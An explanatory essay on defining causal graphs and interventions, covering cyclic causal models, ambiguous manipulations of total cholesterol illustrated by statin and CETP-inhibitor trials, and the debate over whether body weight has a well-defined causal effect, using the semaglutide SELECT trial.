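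If someone clamps the second mass at 80 centimetres, the first comes to rest at 40. If someone clamps the first at 10, the second comes to rest at 50. Each resting position affects the other, so no DAG over the two is true. A graph with arrows both ways predicts both experiments, but the equations for the resting positions don't specify how long the masses take to reach them.

Such models are useful when researchers can't measure fast enough to follow the loop. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) mentions gene regulation and hormone systems as examples.

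### When the equations have no solution, or too many

Equations without loops always have exactly one solution for given noise, but equations with loops may have none or infinitely many. In the supplement to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers and colleagues state that a linear model has exactly one solution if and only if the matrix I − B is invertible, where B contains the variables' coefficients on each other. With two variables, this means the product of the two coefficients must not be 1. In the aspirin model the product is −0.4, so there is exactly one solution.

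Suppose instead that tablets cause headaches, as painkillers can in people who take too many, and that each tablet adds two hours of headache. The product of the two coefficients is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. Substituting one equation into the other gives 0 = N₁ + 0.5 × N₂, which is almost never true, so the model has no observational distribution. If we drop the noise terms, every pair of values with H = 2 × A is a solution. Fixing either variable by hand still gives a clear prediction for the other.

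A system may never reach its solution, even if that solution is unique. Suppose aspirin works as before but people take 1.5 tablets for each extra hour of headache. For the stressful job, the solution is about 3.2 extra hours. But if people respond fully each time, the headaches swing ever more widely, from 7 hours above normal to 1.4 below, then 8.7 above and 3.4 below. If tablets and headaches each move only a tenth of the way at every step, they settle at the solution. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* gives the exact condition for step-by-step adjustment to converge. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) also treats where a loop settles and whether it gets there as separate questions.

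An intervention can also destroy a solution. An earlier version of the 2021 paper, *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016), gives this example:

X₁ = X₂ + N₁

X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + N₂

X₃ = −X₁ + N₃

The first two variables increase each other, and the third restrains them, much like the pressure controller in the wind tunnel. Together the equations have one solution. But if somebody fixes X₃ at 1, the first two equations have a solution only if N₁ + N₂ is exactly −1, which has probability zero. The model then has no interventional distribution to compare with an experiment.

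The supplement's model of a market can fail in a similar way. The price rises while demand exceeds supply and falls while supply exceeds demand. If the government fixes only the supply, the price settles where demand equals supply. If the government fixes both at different levels, the price rises or falls forever.

Other systems never settle even when nobody intervenes. In the standard predator-prey model, which Mooij and colleagues discuss, the numbers of rabbits and wolves keep cycling. If gamekeepers hold the number of wolves constant above a certain level, the rabbits die out. At exactly that level, the number of rabbits stays at its starting value. Below it, the model's equation makes the rabbits multiply without limit, so Mooij and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the rabbits tend to zero at every other level.

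Bongers and colleagues define *simple* models, in which any subset of the equations has exactly one solution for its own variables, whatever the values of the others. Every intervention that replaces equations with fixed values therefore gives exactly one distribution. All models without loops are simple, and so are the aspirin and spring models. *SCOUT* (2026), which presents a method for finding loops from data, notes that a model may not remain simple if an intervention alters an equation instead of replacing it with a fixed value.

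A simple model can also violate the usual Markov property. Bongers and colleagues give an example in which X₁ and X₂ are independent noise and the other two variables form a loop:

X₃ = X₁ × X₄ + N₃

X₄ = X₂ × X₃ + N₄

X₁ and X₂ are dependent given X₃ and X₄, even though X₃ and X₄ together block every path between them by the rules for DAGs. This is because the joint density contains the factor |1 − x₁x₂|, which can't be written as a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. In a linear model with fixed coefficients, the corresponding factor is a constant, and the usual rule still holds as long as each variable has its own noise.

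Loops in general require a stricter rule called σ-separation. Under this rule, the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks a path only if one of its arrows on that path leads out of its loop. A definition of true causal graphs that allowed loops would therefore have to change both the Markov condition and the first condition, that the graph is a DAG.

Some relations at equilibrium have no direction. In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Kalinin (2026) gives the ideal gas law as an example: PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. Heating a gas in a rigid tank raises its pressure, but heating it in a balloon mainly raises its volume. Kalinin concludes that defining an intervention requires specifying both the variable that is set and the one that responds.

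### Whether time belongs in the definition

In the 2009 edition of *Causality*, Pearl says he doesn't use time to decide what causes what because doing so would exclude "cases in which the temporal order is not well-defined". Leaving time out allows one theory to cover both dated variables and systems at rest. Reisach and colleagues, who quote this passage, reply that "time is real" and that we can't avoid its consequences by ignoring it. Without dates, they argue, we can't tell whether the assumption of no loops follows from the order of events or needs separate evidence.

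Mooij and colleagues give two reasons why causality isn't just time order. The first is that one event may precede another without causing it, because both may have a common cause. Reisach and colleagues can accept this, since they require only that causes come first. The second reason, which is closer to Pearl's, is that a variable can be the state in which a system comes to rest, like the position of a mass on a spring, rather than a measurement at a particular moment.

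Even so, every experiment on the springs has a time order. Somebody clamps one mass and later reads the position of the other. The graph with arrows both ways summarises two such experiments, and we could describe each with a dated DAG. Kalinin takes a similar view of physical systems in which every influence takes time to travel. He regards an instantaneous loop as the result of leaving time out, but accepts models with loops as legitimate coarser descriptions.

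The case for giving variables time points is stronger for aspirin. A headache often ends within hours, so there may be no settled state to describe. An experimenter who randomises aspirin also has to decide when to ask about the pain, because a tablet may do little after five minutes and a lot after two hours. The two times then give different experimental distributions, and a graph over just "aspirin" and "headache" can't match both.

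## Total cholesterol: one variable, two opposite experiments

Even when everyone agrees on the time of each measurement, a variable may not specify which experiment a graph describes. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of the cholesterol carried by several kinds of particle in the blood, chiefly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). LDL deposits cholesterol in artery walls and causes heart disease. People with more HDL have less heart disease, and for decades many researchers believed that HDL protected them. If they were right, an experimenter could raise someone's total cholesterol harmfully, by raising LDL, or beneficially, by raising HDL.

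### Setting the total to medium

The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), make up some numbers for this case. LDL and HDL are each either low or high, independently of each other. Their probabilities give the following population:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 40% |
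| high | low | medium | 12% | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 80% |
| high | high | high | 8% | 30% |

Overall, 48% of people have heart disease, compared with 61% of those with medium total cholesterol. Setting everyone's total to medium lowers the overall rate to 10% if it is done with high HDL and low LDL, but raises it to 80% if it is done with low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*, because the total doesn't determine the levels of HDL and LDL, which affect the disease.

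Spirtes and Scheines consider several answers acceptable when someone asks what effect setting total cholesterol to medium would have. One could give the whole range of results, weight them by how probable each mix seems, or answer "can't tell". They consider it misleading to give a single figure with no warning that other figures were possible, and a randomised trial would do this. If the trial's diet happened to raise HDL, the researchers would report 10%, and nothing in their data would show that another diet could have led to 80%. Two properly randomised trials could therefore contradict each other.

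### Three ways to add one unit

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use a linear version. LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and

disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise

The noise also has variance 1. Disease is a score here, not a diagnosis, and all values are deviations from the average, so they can be negative.

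Suppose that a researcher has measured only total cholesterol and disease, and fits the graph total → disease. The total has variance 2, and its covariance with disease is 2 − 1 = 1, so the fitted line has a slope of ½. The graph therefore predicts that raising everyone's total by 1 will raise the average disease score by 0.5. What actually happens depends on how the total goes up:

| Action | Change in total | Change in average disease score |
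|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Raise each by 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The half-and-half action matches the prediction because it reproduces the natural mix of LDL and HDL. The two vary equally, so people whose total is 1 above average have, on average, an extra half unit of each. The fitted slope describes how those people differ from average people, and the action changes average people in the same way.

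The match depends on the population. If LDL had variance 4, it would account for four fifths of the excess in people with high totals, and the fitted slope would be 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. Raising each part by half a unit would still add only 0.5.

Whether total → disease is a true causal graph therefore depends on what counts as randomising total cholesterol. It is true if experimenters always preserve the natural mix of LDL and HDL, but if they change only LDL, no graph over these two variables is true. The arrow from total to disease predicts 0.5 instead of 2, the reversed arrow predicts no change, and the graph with no arrow can't account for the correlation. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that researchers could discover that the prediction is wrong without knowing that LDL and HDL exist, although they would first have to accept that the action was an intervention on total cholesterol.

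### Confounding with nothing hidden

When a graph fits the observations but fails in an experiment, people usually suspect a hidden common cause, as in the hormone studies. In the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL are independent, and nothing else influences both them and the disease. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a summary variable can appear confounded even without a hidden common cause.

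Their example is a shop with two products whose sales vary independently. The owner wants to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Suppose one product costs £10 and the other £2, and their sales vary equally. In the shop's records, each extra item goes with £6 of extra revenue. If the owner sells more items in the usual mix, each one brings in £6. But if the owner advertises only the cheap product, each extra item brings in £2, as if something else had been driving both sales and revenue.

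We can see where this comes from by writing the cholesterol equation in three equivalent ways:

- disease = 2 × total − 3 × HDL + noise
- disease = −1 × total + 3 × LDL + noise
- disease = 0.5 × total + 1.5 × (LDL − HDL) + noise

The first version is useful to an experimenter who changes only LDL. HDL stays fixed in that experiment, but in the observational data it is correlated with total cholesterol, which includes it, and it also affects the disease at any given total. HDL therefore behaves exactly like an unmeasured common cause. If the experimenter changes only HDL, LDL is the confounder instead. In the last version, the leftover term is the difference between LDL and HDL, which is uncorrelated with their sum, so the confounding disappears.

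A statistician will find that each extra unit of total cholesterol raises the disease score by 2 after adjusting for HDL, but lowers it by 1 after adjusting for LDL. Both estimates are correct, but they describe the effects of different experiments.

Zhu and colleagues prove that an experiment using the natural mix always matches the observational data if the parts are unconfounded with the outcome. The experimenter sets the total and draws the parts from the distribution they usually have at that total, without needing to know what each part does. In equilibrium thermodynamics the natural mix arises by itself, since a gas at a given volume and pressure has the same distribution of molecular states whether somebody set those values or merely observed them. A retailer with thousands of products could reproduce it only at some expense, and it's hard to imagine a diet or drug that would do so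 for cholesterol.

Conversely, even if a hidden cause influences both the parts and the outcome, the experimenter can sometimes choose a mix that reproduces the observed relation, so that the total looks unconfounded.

### What the data can still reveal

Spirtes and Scheines ask how much an algorithm can learn from observational data if manipulations may be ambiguous. They add two more diseases to their example. HDL causes Disease 1, raising its probability from 20% to 90%, and LDL causes Disease 2. The researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease and the two added diseases, but not HDL or LDL.

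The two diseases are independent of each other, and both are correlated with the total. Normally this pattern means that the total is a collider, with arrows pointing into it, so an algorithm would conclude that changing the total has no effect on either disease. That is wrong here, because raising the total by raising HDL causes a great deal of Disease 1. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity has to return "can't tell". Of the twelve questions of the form "what does changing this variable do to that one?", the number with a definite answer drops from six to two. The two remaining answers are that neither of the added diseases affects the other.

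The algorithm does better if heart disease depends only on the total. In another version of the example, the risk is 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium one and 80% at a high one, whatever the mix. Spirtes and Scheines then call the effect of the total on heart disease *determinate*. There is evidence of this in the data, because Diseases 1 and 2 carry information about the mix but no longer help to predict heart disease among people with the same total. The algorithm can therefore infer that setting the total to medium would give a rate of 30%, however it was done. It still can't predict what would happen to Disease 1, so the same manipulation can be well defined for one outcome and ambiguous for another.

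The graph has arrows from both LDL and HDL to heart disease, and those arrows don't imply that the mix is irrelevant. The mix is irrelevant only because two of the risks happen to be equal. This violates faithfulness, much as the perfect sluice keeper did, so Spirtes and Scheines have to weaken that assumption to allow for determinate effects. They also found cases where no simple correction to the algorithm's answers was both reliable and informative, and they left open whether a general method exists.

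### When a sum has a single effect

A summary variable has a well-defined effect on an outcome if every way of reaching a given value leads to the same result. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out how much this demands of a sum in a linear model. Suppose that a treatment raises total cholesterol by 1, of which d comes from LDL and 1 − d from HDL. The disease score then changes by

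2 × d − (1 − d) = 3d − 1

The share d can fall outside the range 0 to 1. For example, a treatment that raises LDL by 2 and lowers HDL by 1 raises total cholesterol by 1 and the disease score by 5. An experimenter could therefore get any effect on the disease score by choosing d. The choice matters unless LDL and HDL have the same effect per unit, in which case there is little reason to distinguish them.

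Tsao and colleagues are mainly concerned with instrumental variables, which researchers use when they can't run an experiment. An instrument, such as a genetic variant that raises cholesterol, shifts the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. In this example, a variant that raises only LDL would give an estimate of 2, and one that raises only HDL would give −1. Each estimate applies to a drug only if the drug changes LDL and HDL in the same proportions as the variant. According to *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025), randomly assigned treatments have the same problem, because a comparison between two values of a summary can mix comparisons between quite different treatments.

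### Statins and torcetrapib

Real drugs change LDL and HDL in very different proportions. Statins mainly lower LDL. In the Scandinavian 4S trial of 1994, 4,444 people with angina or a previous heart attack took either simvastatin or a placebo for about five years. Simvastatin cut total cholesterol by 25% and LDL by 35%, and raised HDL by 8%. In the simvastatin group 8% died, compared with 12% in the placebo group.

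Other drugs raise HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. Most of them also lower LDL, so by the stylised equation they should help in two ways. Torcetrapib was the first to reach a large outcome trial. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk, all of whom took a statin, and randomly assigned half of them to take torcetrapib as well. After a year, the drug had raised their HDL by 72% and lowered their LDL by 25%. But Pfizer, the manufacturer, stopped the trial in December 2006 because 93 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 in the other group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19).

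Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg on average and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and lose potassium. Neither effect goes through cholesterol, so the trial was a sound experiment on torcetrapib but not on cholesterol. In a graph, the drug would need extra arrows that bypass LDL and HDL. These extra effects are a different problem from ambiguity, because someone who knew exactly how torcetrapib would change LDL and HDL would still have made the wrong prediction.

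Three more drugs of this class went through large trials between 2012 and 2017. The ratios compare rates of heart attacks and similar events with those on placebo, although each trial counted a slightly different set of events:

| Drug and trial | Patients | LDL | HDL | Ratio of event rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE) | 15,067 | −25% | +72% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES) | 15,871 | little change | +31% to +40% | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
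| Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE) | 12,092 | −31% | +133% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL) | 30,449 | −18% (all non-HDL) | +104% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

None of the later drugs increased deaths, which suggests that torcetrapib's own side effects did the damage and not the blocking of CETP.

The test of dalcetrapib came closest to an experiment on HDL alone, and the drug showed no benefit. The −1 in the stylised equation therefore probably greatly overstates the benefit of raising HDL, and people with high HDL may have healthier hearts for other reasons. *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), published by the maker of the newest drug in the class, also attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL rather than higher HDL.

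Anacetrapib raised HDL by 43 mg/dL and lowered all other cholesterol by 17 mg/dL, so it raised total cholesterol by about 26 mg/dL while preventing heart attacks. Simvastatin also prevented heart attacks, but it lowered total cholesterol. A graph with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease can't correctly predict the effects of both drugs.

LDL is a much better predictor. In an interview by Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, Ray, a professor at Imperial College London who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs, gives the rule of thumb that each reduction of 38 mg/dL in LDL cuts cardiovascular events by 22%. By this rule, anacetrapib's 17 mg/dL reduction should cut events by about 10%, and the trial found 9%. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 25 mg/dL, which should have prevented about 15% of events, but it prevented none.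 That trial lasted only about two years, which may partly explain the result.

### The newest drug in the class

Obicetrapib also blocks CETP, but its developers present it as a drug for lowering LDL. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reports a conference talk that recommended CETP inhibitors for high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL targets. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* describes the main trial so far, BROADWAY, in which 2,530 patients already on the strongest treatment they could tolerate took obicetrapib or a placebo for a year, in a 2:1 ratio. Menarini Group (2024), which sells the drug in Europe, announced 21% fewer major cardiovascular events.

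That result is weaker than it sounds. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) combines BROADWAY with a trial of 354 people with inherited high cholesterol, and ConsultantLive reports that only 123 people in the combined group had a cardiovascular event. With so few events, a gap of 21% or more in either direction would occur by chance more than one time in five if the drug did nothing. The figure is consistent with Ray's rule, which predicts about 18% from the extra fall in LDL.

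In the same combined data, total cholesterol rose by 32 mg/dL, even more than anacetrapib raised it. HDL rose by 68 mg/dL and all other cholesterol fell by 36 mg/dL.

PREVAIL, a trial designed to count cardiovascular events, will be a much better test. It had an interim analysis planned for the last quarter of 2026, and PharmaNow reports that results are expected in early 2027. The European Commission approved obicetrapib before then, in September 2026, but requires the company to submit the final results, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib* (2026).

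### Where splitting would stop

In the stylised example, replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL solves the problem completely. The graph LDL → disease ← HDL predicts the result of all three actions, without requiring a definition of what it means to set the total. But in real blood, LDL cholesterol is also a summary variable.

The usual LDL measurement includes cholesterol in a related particle called lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a). The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) describes a test of pelacarsen, which targets this particle, in more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease. The drug reduced Lp(a) by 78%, but cardiovascular events were no less common than on placebo. Ray still considers Lp(a) a cause of heart disease because of the genetic evidence. He suggests that it may make the deposits in arteries less stable instead of enlarging them, and that lowering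 it might help people who have not yet developed the disease. Whether or not he is right, a fall in measured LDL that comes from Lp(a) may not benefit patients as much as one that comes from ordinary LDL.

The amount of cholesterol also differs from the number of particles that carry it. Each LDL particle contains one molecule of a protein called ApoB, so measuring ApoB gives the number of particles. According to ConsultantLive, obicetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by 38% but ApoB by only 22%. If the particles cause the harm, rather than the cholesterol inside them, Ray's rule will overestimate the benefit of drugs of this kind, which could be another reason why evacetrapib failed.

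It makes sense to stop splitting a variable when further distinctions no longer change the outcome, at least for the treatments anyone is considering. Ray thinks LDL is close to that point. He says that drugs have lowered LDL through five different pathways and that all five have prevented cardiovascular events. Regulators evidently find this persuasive, since in July 2026 they approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL by more than half, before anyone had tested whether it prevents heart attacks. But these results don't guarantee that lowering LDL through a sixth pathway would also work, and dividing cholesterol into more types of particle would not have revealed torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone.

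Splitting variables also makes the experiments harder, because the finer the variables are, the less likely a drug is to change just one of them. Several new drugs target remnant cholesterol, the part carried by neither LDL nor HDL, by blocking the protein ANGPTL3 or ANGPTL4. Ray warns that when a drug blocks either protein, some of the effect passes to the other, so the benefit may be smaller than the genetic evidence suggests.

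## Body weight: a variable with no agreed way to randomise it

Drugs can at least change LDL and HDL in different proportions. Peters and colleagues say that splitting a variable resolves disputes about the right experiment only sometimes. Fewer people would know how to randomise a person's tolerance than a medical treatment, and they wonder whether such an experiment would include "other changes of his personality, too". A course that makes people more tolerant may also make them more patient, so two researchers could run different experiments and both call it randomising tolerance.

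Their suggested requirement is that most people agree on what the experiment should look like. This is harder to meet for body weight, even though anyone with scales can measure it and most people think they know what it means to change it.

### How the weight comes off

Many observational studies have found that obese people die earlier. They usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that these studies don't specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. Different ways of bringing the same person to the same BMI may lead to different risks of death. For example, exercise also strengthens the heart, stomach surgery has its own risks, and cancer can cause both weight loss and death.

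Suppose that people with a BMI of 32 have a 10% risk of dying within ten years, and that three otherwise similar groups get down to 27 by different routes. The numbers are invented:

| Route from 32 to 27 | Risk of death | Share of those who lose weight in ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | 9% | 50% |
| Exercise | 7% | 20% |
| Serious illness | 25% | 30% |

A study that only observes people whose BMI falls to 27 will find a risk of 13.4%, so weight loss will look harmful. If a health programme puts half its members on a diet and gets the other half to exercise, the risk among its members will be 8%.

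Healthcare Economist's *John DiNardo hates Freakonomics* (2008) quotes a real example from the economist John DiNardo. The slimming drug Redux turned out to cause heart problems. The consensus was that these were side effects of the drug, since nobody thought that being less obese had damaged the patients' hearts. DiNardo concluded that it makes more sense to discuss the effect of Redux or of exercise than the effect of obesity.

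Hernán and Taubman state the problem in terms of an assumption called *consistency*. Let Y(27) be the outcome a man would have if something set his BMI to 27. Consistency requires that if his BMI is in fact 27, his observed outcome is Y(27). If he would survive after reaching 27 through exercise but die after reaching it through illness, Y(27) has no single value for the observed outcome to equal.

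Almost every treatment comes in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding, which may last a week or many months, with or without bottles of formula. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency allows for such variety as long as the differences do not meaningfully affect the outcome.

When they do have an influence, researchers can make the version part of the question. VanderWeele and Hernán show how to estimate the effect of one version compared with another, and the effect of a treatment whose versions occur in fixed proportions. For the example, that second quantity is

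risk at BMI 27 = the sum, over the routes k, of g(k) × risk(27, k)

where g(k) is the share of people who take route k. The shares in the table give 13.4%, and the health programme's shares give 8%. Both are well-defined effects of reaching a BMI of 27, and anyone who reports one of them has to report g as well. VanderWeele and Hernán also point out that researchers create versions themselves when they turn a scale into a yes-or-no variable. "Obese", for instance, covers BMIs of 31 and 45.

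It is still hard to know when to stop adding detail. Hernán's rule is to continue "until no meaningful vagueness remains". His illustration, reproduced in teaching slides from Princeton, starts by asking whether drinking a swig of fresh water kills. The answer changes if the water comes from the Broad Street pump, the source of a cholera outbreak in London in 1854. But Londoners who did not know that water could carry cholera had no reason to consider the choice of pump meaningful, so how well the rule works depends on how much people know about what affects the outcome.

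### Pearl's defence of the arrow

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, thinks this argument confuses a state of the body with the means of reaching it. In a structural equation model, the operation do(weight = 80 kg) replaces the equation for weight and leaves the equation for death unchanged, so the result of the operation can't depend on whether the person dieted or exercised. Consistency then needs no separate assumption, because setting weight to 80 kg changes nothing for someone who already weighs 80 kg.

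Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" adding 1% to the fat content of a certain muscle and letting the rest of the body respond as it always has. No doctor can do this, but Pearl doesn't think that matters. Physicists often reason this way. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the amount of gas, its temperature or its volume, yet we can still discuss how tyre pressure affects the ride. Doctors also regard blood pressure as a cause of organ damage, although every drug that lowers it has other effects. Pearl argues that if a variable had effects only when every way of changing it gave the same result, blood pressure would have no effects.

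These examples show that scientists talk about such effects, but not that doing so is useful. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives three uses. The first is to set an upper limit: if we know how strongly weight affects the heart, we know the most that any treatment can achieve *by way of weight*. If a treatment achieves more, the excess must come from its other effects.

The second use is predicting the effects of new treatments. Suppose a diet affects blood pressure only through weight. Its effect is then

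E(Y | do(diet)) = the sum, over the weights x, of p(x | do(diet)) × E(Y | do(x))

where E stands for the average. If a trial of one diet finds that people lose 4 kg and that their blood pressure falls by 4 points, each kilogram is worth about one point in a linear model. A short study of a new diet that takes off 7 kg then lets us predict a fall of 7 points before anyone has measured blood pressure on it. The figure of one point per kilogram is the effect of weight, which nobody has set directly.

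Pearl's third use of a do-expression is as a step in a calculation. For example, we can work out the effect of smoking on cancer from observational data by using the formula with a measured intermediate step M, where M is the tar in people's lungs. The derivation includes do(tar), but we can check the final answer about smoking without putting tar into anyone's lungs. Pearl compares this to using imaginary numbers to prove a fact about real ones.

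He also rejects the objection that such effects are untestable. A graph that includes weight usually has implications for actions that people can take, and an experiment on those actions can refute the graph. Astronomers found Neptune in a similar way, by noticing that Uranus was not where they had predicted.

This is a strong defence of putting weight in a graph, but it doesn't establish the size of weight's effect. In the invented example, Pearl would divide each change in risk into an effect of weight and an effect of the route. Losing five BMI points might lower the risk by 1 percentage point. Dieting would then have no effect of its own, exercise would lower the risk by another 2 percentage points, and illness would raise it by 16. But the results would be the same if weight had no effect and the separate effects of dieting, exercise and illness were −1, −3 and +15 percentage points.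 Trials of the three routes determine only the sums. To separate the parts, researchers need a route they know has no side effects, or good measurements of the side effects.

Pearl also concedes that BMI is a coarse proxy for obesity, which a list of bodily measurements would describe better. His argument is therefore much stronger for an arrow from that list than for an arrow from weight. Two people who each weigh 80 kg may carry very different amounts of fat and muscle, so setting someone's weight to 80 kg doesn't specify how much of each they should have. Pearl says that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", generally gives a range of results.

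### Semaglutide and the heart

Semaglutide is an injected drug that imitates a gut hormone and makes people eat less. The SELECT trial, paid for by the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, tested whether semaglutide also prevents heart attacks and strokes. Deanfield, Lincoff and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes by baseline and changes in adiposity measurements*. In 41 countries, 17,604 people aged 45 or over took semaglutide or a placebo once a week. All had a BMI of at least 27 and cardiovascular disease, and none had diabetes. After an average of 40 months, 6.5% of the semaglutide group had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 0.80 (0.72 to 0.90).

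Both sides of the debate can accept this result, because everyone agrees on how to randomise a weekly injection. The disagreement begins when someone asks whether the drug worked by making people lighter. The semaglutide group lost about 8.5% more of their weight than the placebo group did, but people who lost more weight were not consistently better off. The table shows cardiovascular events per 100 patients per year after week 20, by how patients' weight had changed up to then:

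| Weight by week 20 | Semaglutide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Down by 5% or more | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Down by less than 5% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Up | 2.6 | 2.5 |

In the placebo group, the people who lost the most weight had the worst outcomes. Deanfield and colleagues suspect that some of them were ill and had lost weight unintentionally. On semaglutide, most people who lost that much presumably did so because of the drug. The same weight loss was therefore associated with quite different risks depending on its cause, as Hernán and Taubman would expect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the trial randomised who got the drug and not who lost weight.

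The benefit also came early. In the first 20 weeks, while most patients were still working up to the full dose, 52 people in the semaglutide group had an event, compared with 90 in the placebo group.

To estimate how much of the benefit came from changes in weight, Deanfield and colleagues compared the two groups again after adjusting for each patient's changing weight. The hazard ratio rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. When they adjusted instead for waist size, which reflects the fat around the organs better than weight does, it rose to 0.86. This suggests that a smaller waist accounted for, or at least accompanied, about a third of the benefit.

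Adjusting for weight introduces bias because semaglutide and illness both lower weight, which makes weight a collider between them in the causal graph. Among people who have lost the same amount of weight, those on placebo are more likely to be ill. The adjustment therefore overstates semaglutide's benefit at any given weight and understates the share of the benefit that comes from weight loss.

Colhoun, Lincoff and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction*, published the full analysis of the same trial in September 2026. Their main method estimates what would have happened to the semaglutide group if their weights or waists had changed as they did on placebo. For waist size, it works like this. After three years, 94.1% of the semaglutide group and 93.0% of the placebo group had had no event, a difference of 1.2 points before rounding. With the placebo group's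 waist measurements, an estimated 93.4% of the semaglutide group would have had none. About 0.4 points of the benefit would therefore have remained, so roughly two thirds of it ran through the waist. Colhoun and colleagues also used a method much like the earlier one. The estimated shares of the benefit were:

| | Main method | Adjusting the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 19.5% (−33.0 to 110.7) | 9.1% (−23.5 to 49.3) |
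| Waist | 64.0% (27.5 to 179.6) | 32.0% (12.6 to 73.9) |
| Weight and waist together | 12.3% (−42.6 to 92.6) | 6.9% (−27.0 to 46.4) |

Weight and waist together seem to explain less than either does alone. Colhoun and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden common causes, such as illness and frailty, though it could also happen if one route did harm while the other did good. They add that the link between weight change and health "varies by the cause of the change". This is Hernán and Taubman's argument, although Colhoun and colleagues were trying to measure the effect of weight.

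The problem affects this kind of analysis in general. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a rehabilitation trial in which physical activity was the possible intermediate step. To interpret the result, the researchers had to assume that every way of reaching a given level of activity would have the same effect on patients' legs, and they admit that this assumption was at best approximately true.

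Pearl's ceiling works better here than the direct estimates. Based on the average weights in each BMI group, patients weighed about 97 kg at the start, so those on semaglutide lost roughly 8 kg more than those on placebo. Among patients on semaglutide, each 5 kg of lower starting weight was associated with a 4% lower risk. If this were the true effect of weight, losing 8 kg would prevent 6% or 7% of events. The placebo group's figure of 1% per 5 kg would give about 2%. With either figure, most of the 20% reduction would come through other routes, such as lower inflammation or direct effects on the arteries. The calculation assumes that heavy and light patients differ in risk only because of their weight, which is doubtful. If heavier patients tended to be healthier in other ways (they were younger, for example), the ceiling would be higher.

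Another of Pearl's examples works less well for semaglutide. A salesman offers a drug that reduces obesity, and the customer turns it down because she knows that obesity affects nothing she cares about. If weight has little influence on heart attacks, a customer who reasoned this way would have turned down semaglutide, which prevents a fifth of them. She could safely refuse only if she knew that the drug had no other effects. Pearl is more careful in his later paper, where the ceiling covers only the part of a drug's effect that goes through weight.

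The trial also shows which decisions depend on the effect of weight. Deanfield and colleagues argue that doctors shouldn't assume semaglutide isn't working for a patient who stays heavy. An experiment could settle this without assuming that weight is a cause, by randomly choosing which of those patients stay on the drug. But a company that wants to know whether its next weight-loss drug will protect the heart has no such trial yet, so it needs to know how much of semaglutide's benefit came from weight loss. The estimates so far are compatible with both none and all of the benefit.

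### Altitude, sex and race

People can also agree about an arrow without agreeing on any experiment. Textbooks often use the graph altitude → temperature, and few readers doubt that mountain towns are cold because they are high up. Reisach and colleagues object that the interventions would involve "raising cities or changing their climate".

A city could be raised in more than one way. On top of a tower, it would be surrounded by the cold air at that height. On a raised plateau, the sun would heat the ground around it, and summers would be warmer than on the tower. People accept the arrow from altitude to temperature because every version they can think of makes the city colder, and because they know that air cools as it rises and expands. This is enough to settle the arrow's direction, but a true causal graph must predict the whole distribution of temperatures, which would differ between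 the tower and the plateau. The absence of an arrow from temperature to altitude is easier to check, since anyone can heat a building and see that its altitude doesn't change.

Even heating a town raises the question of what else changes. VanderWeele (2018) proposes that a hypothetical intervention is well defined if the state of the universe and the laws of nature determine the outcome. In a passage that Pearl quotes, he notes that for a town to be warmer, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might have to be different too. Pearl would hold all of these at their current values and change only the town's temperature. His version gives a definite answer, but it may not answer any question that arises in weather forecasting.

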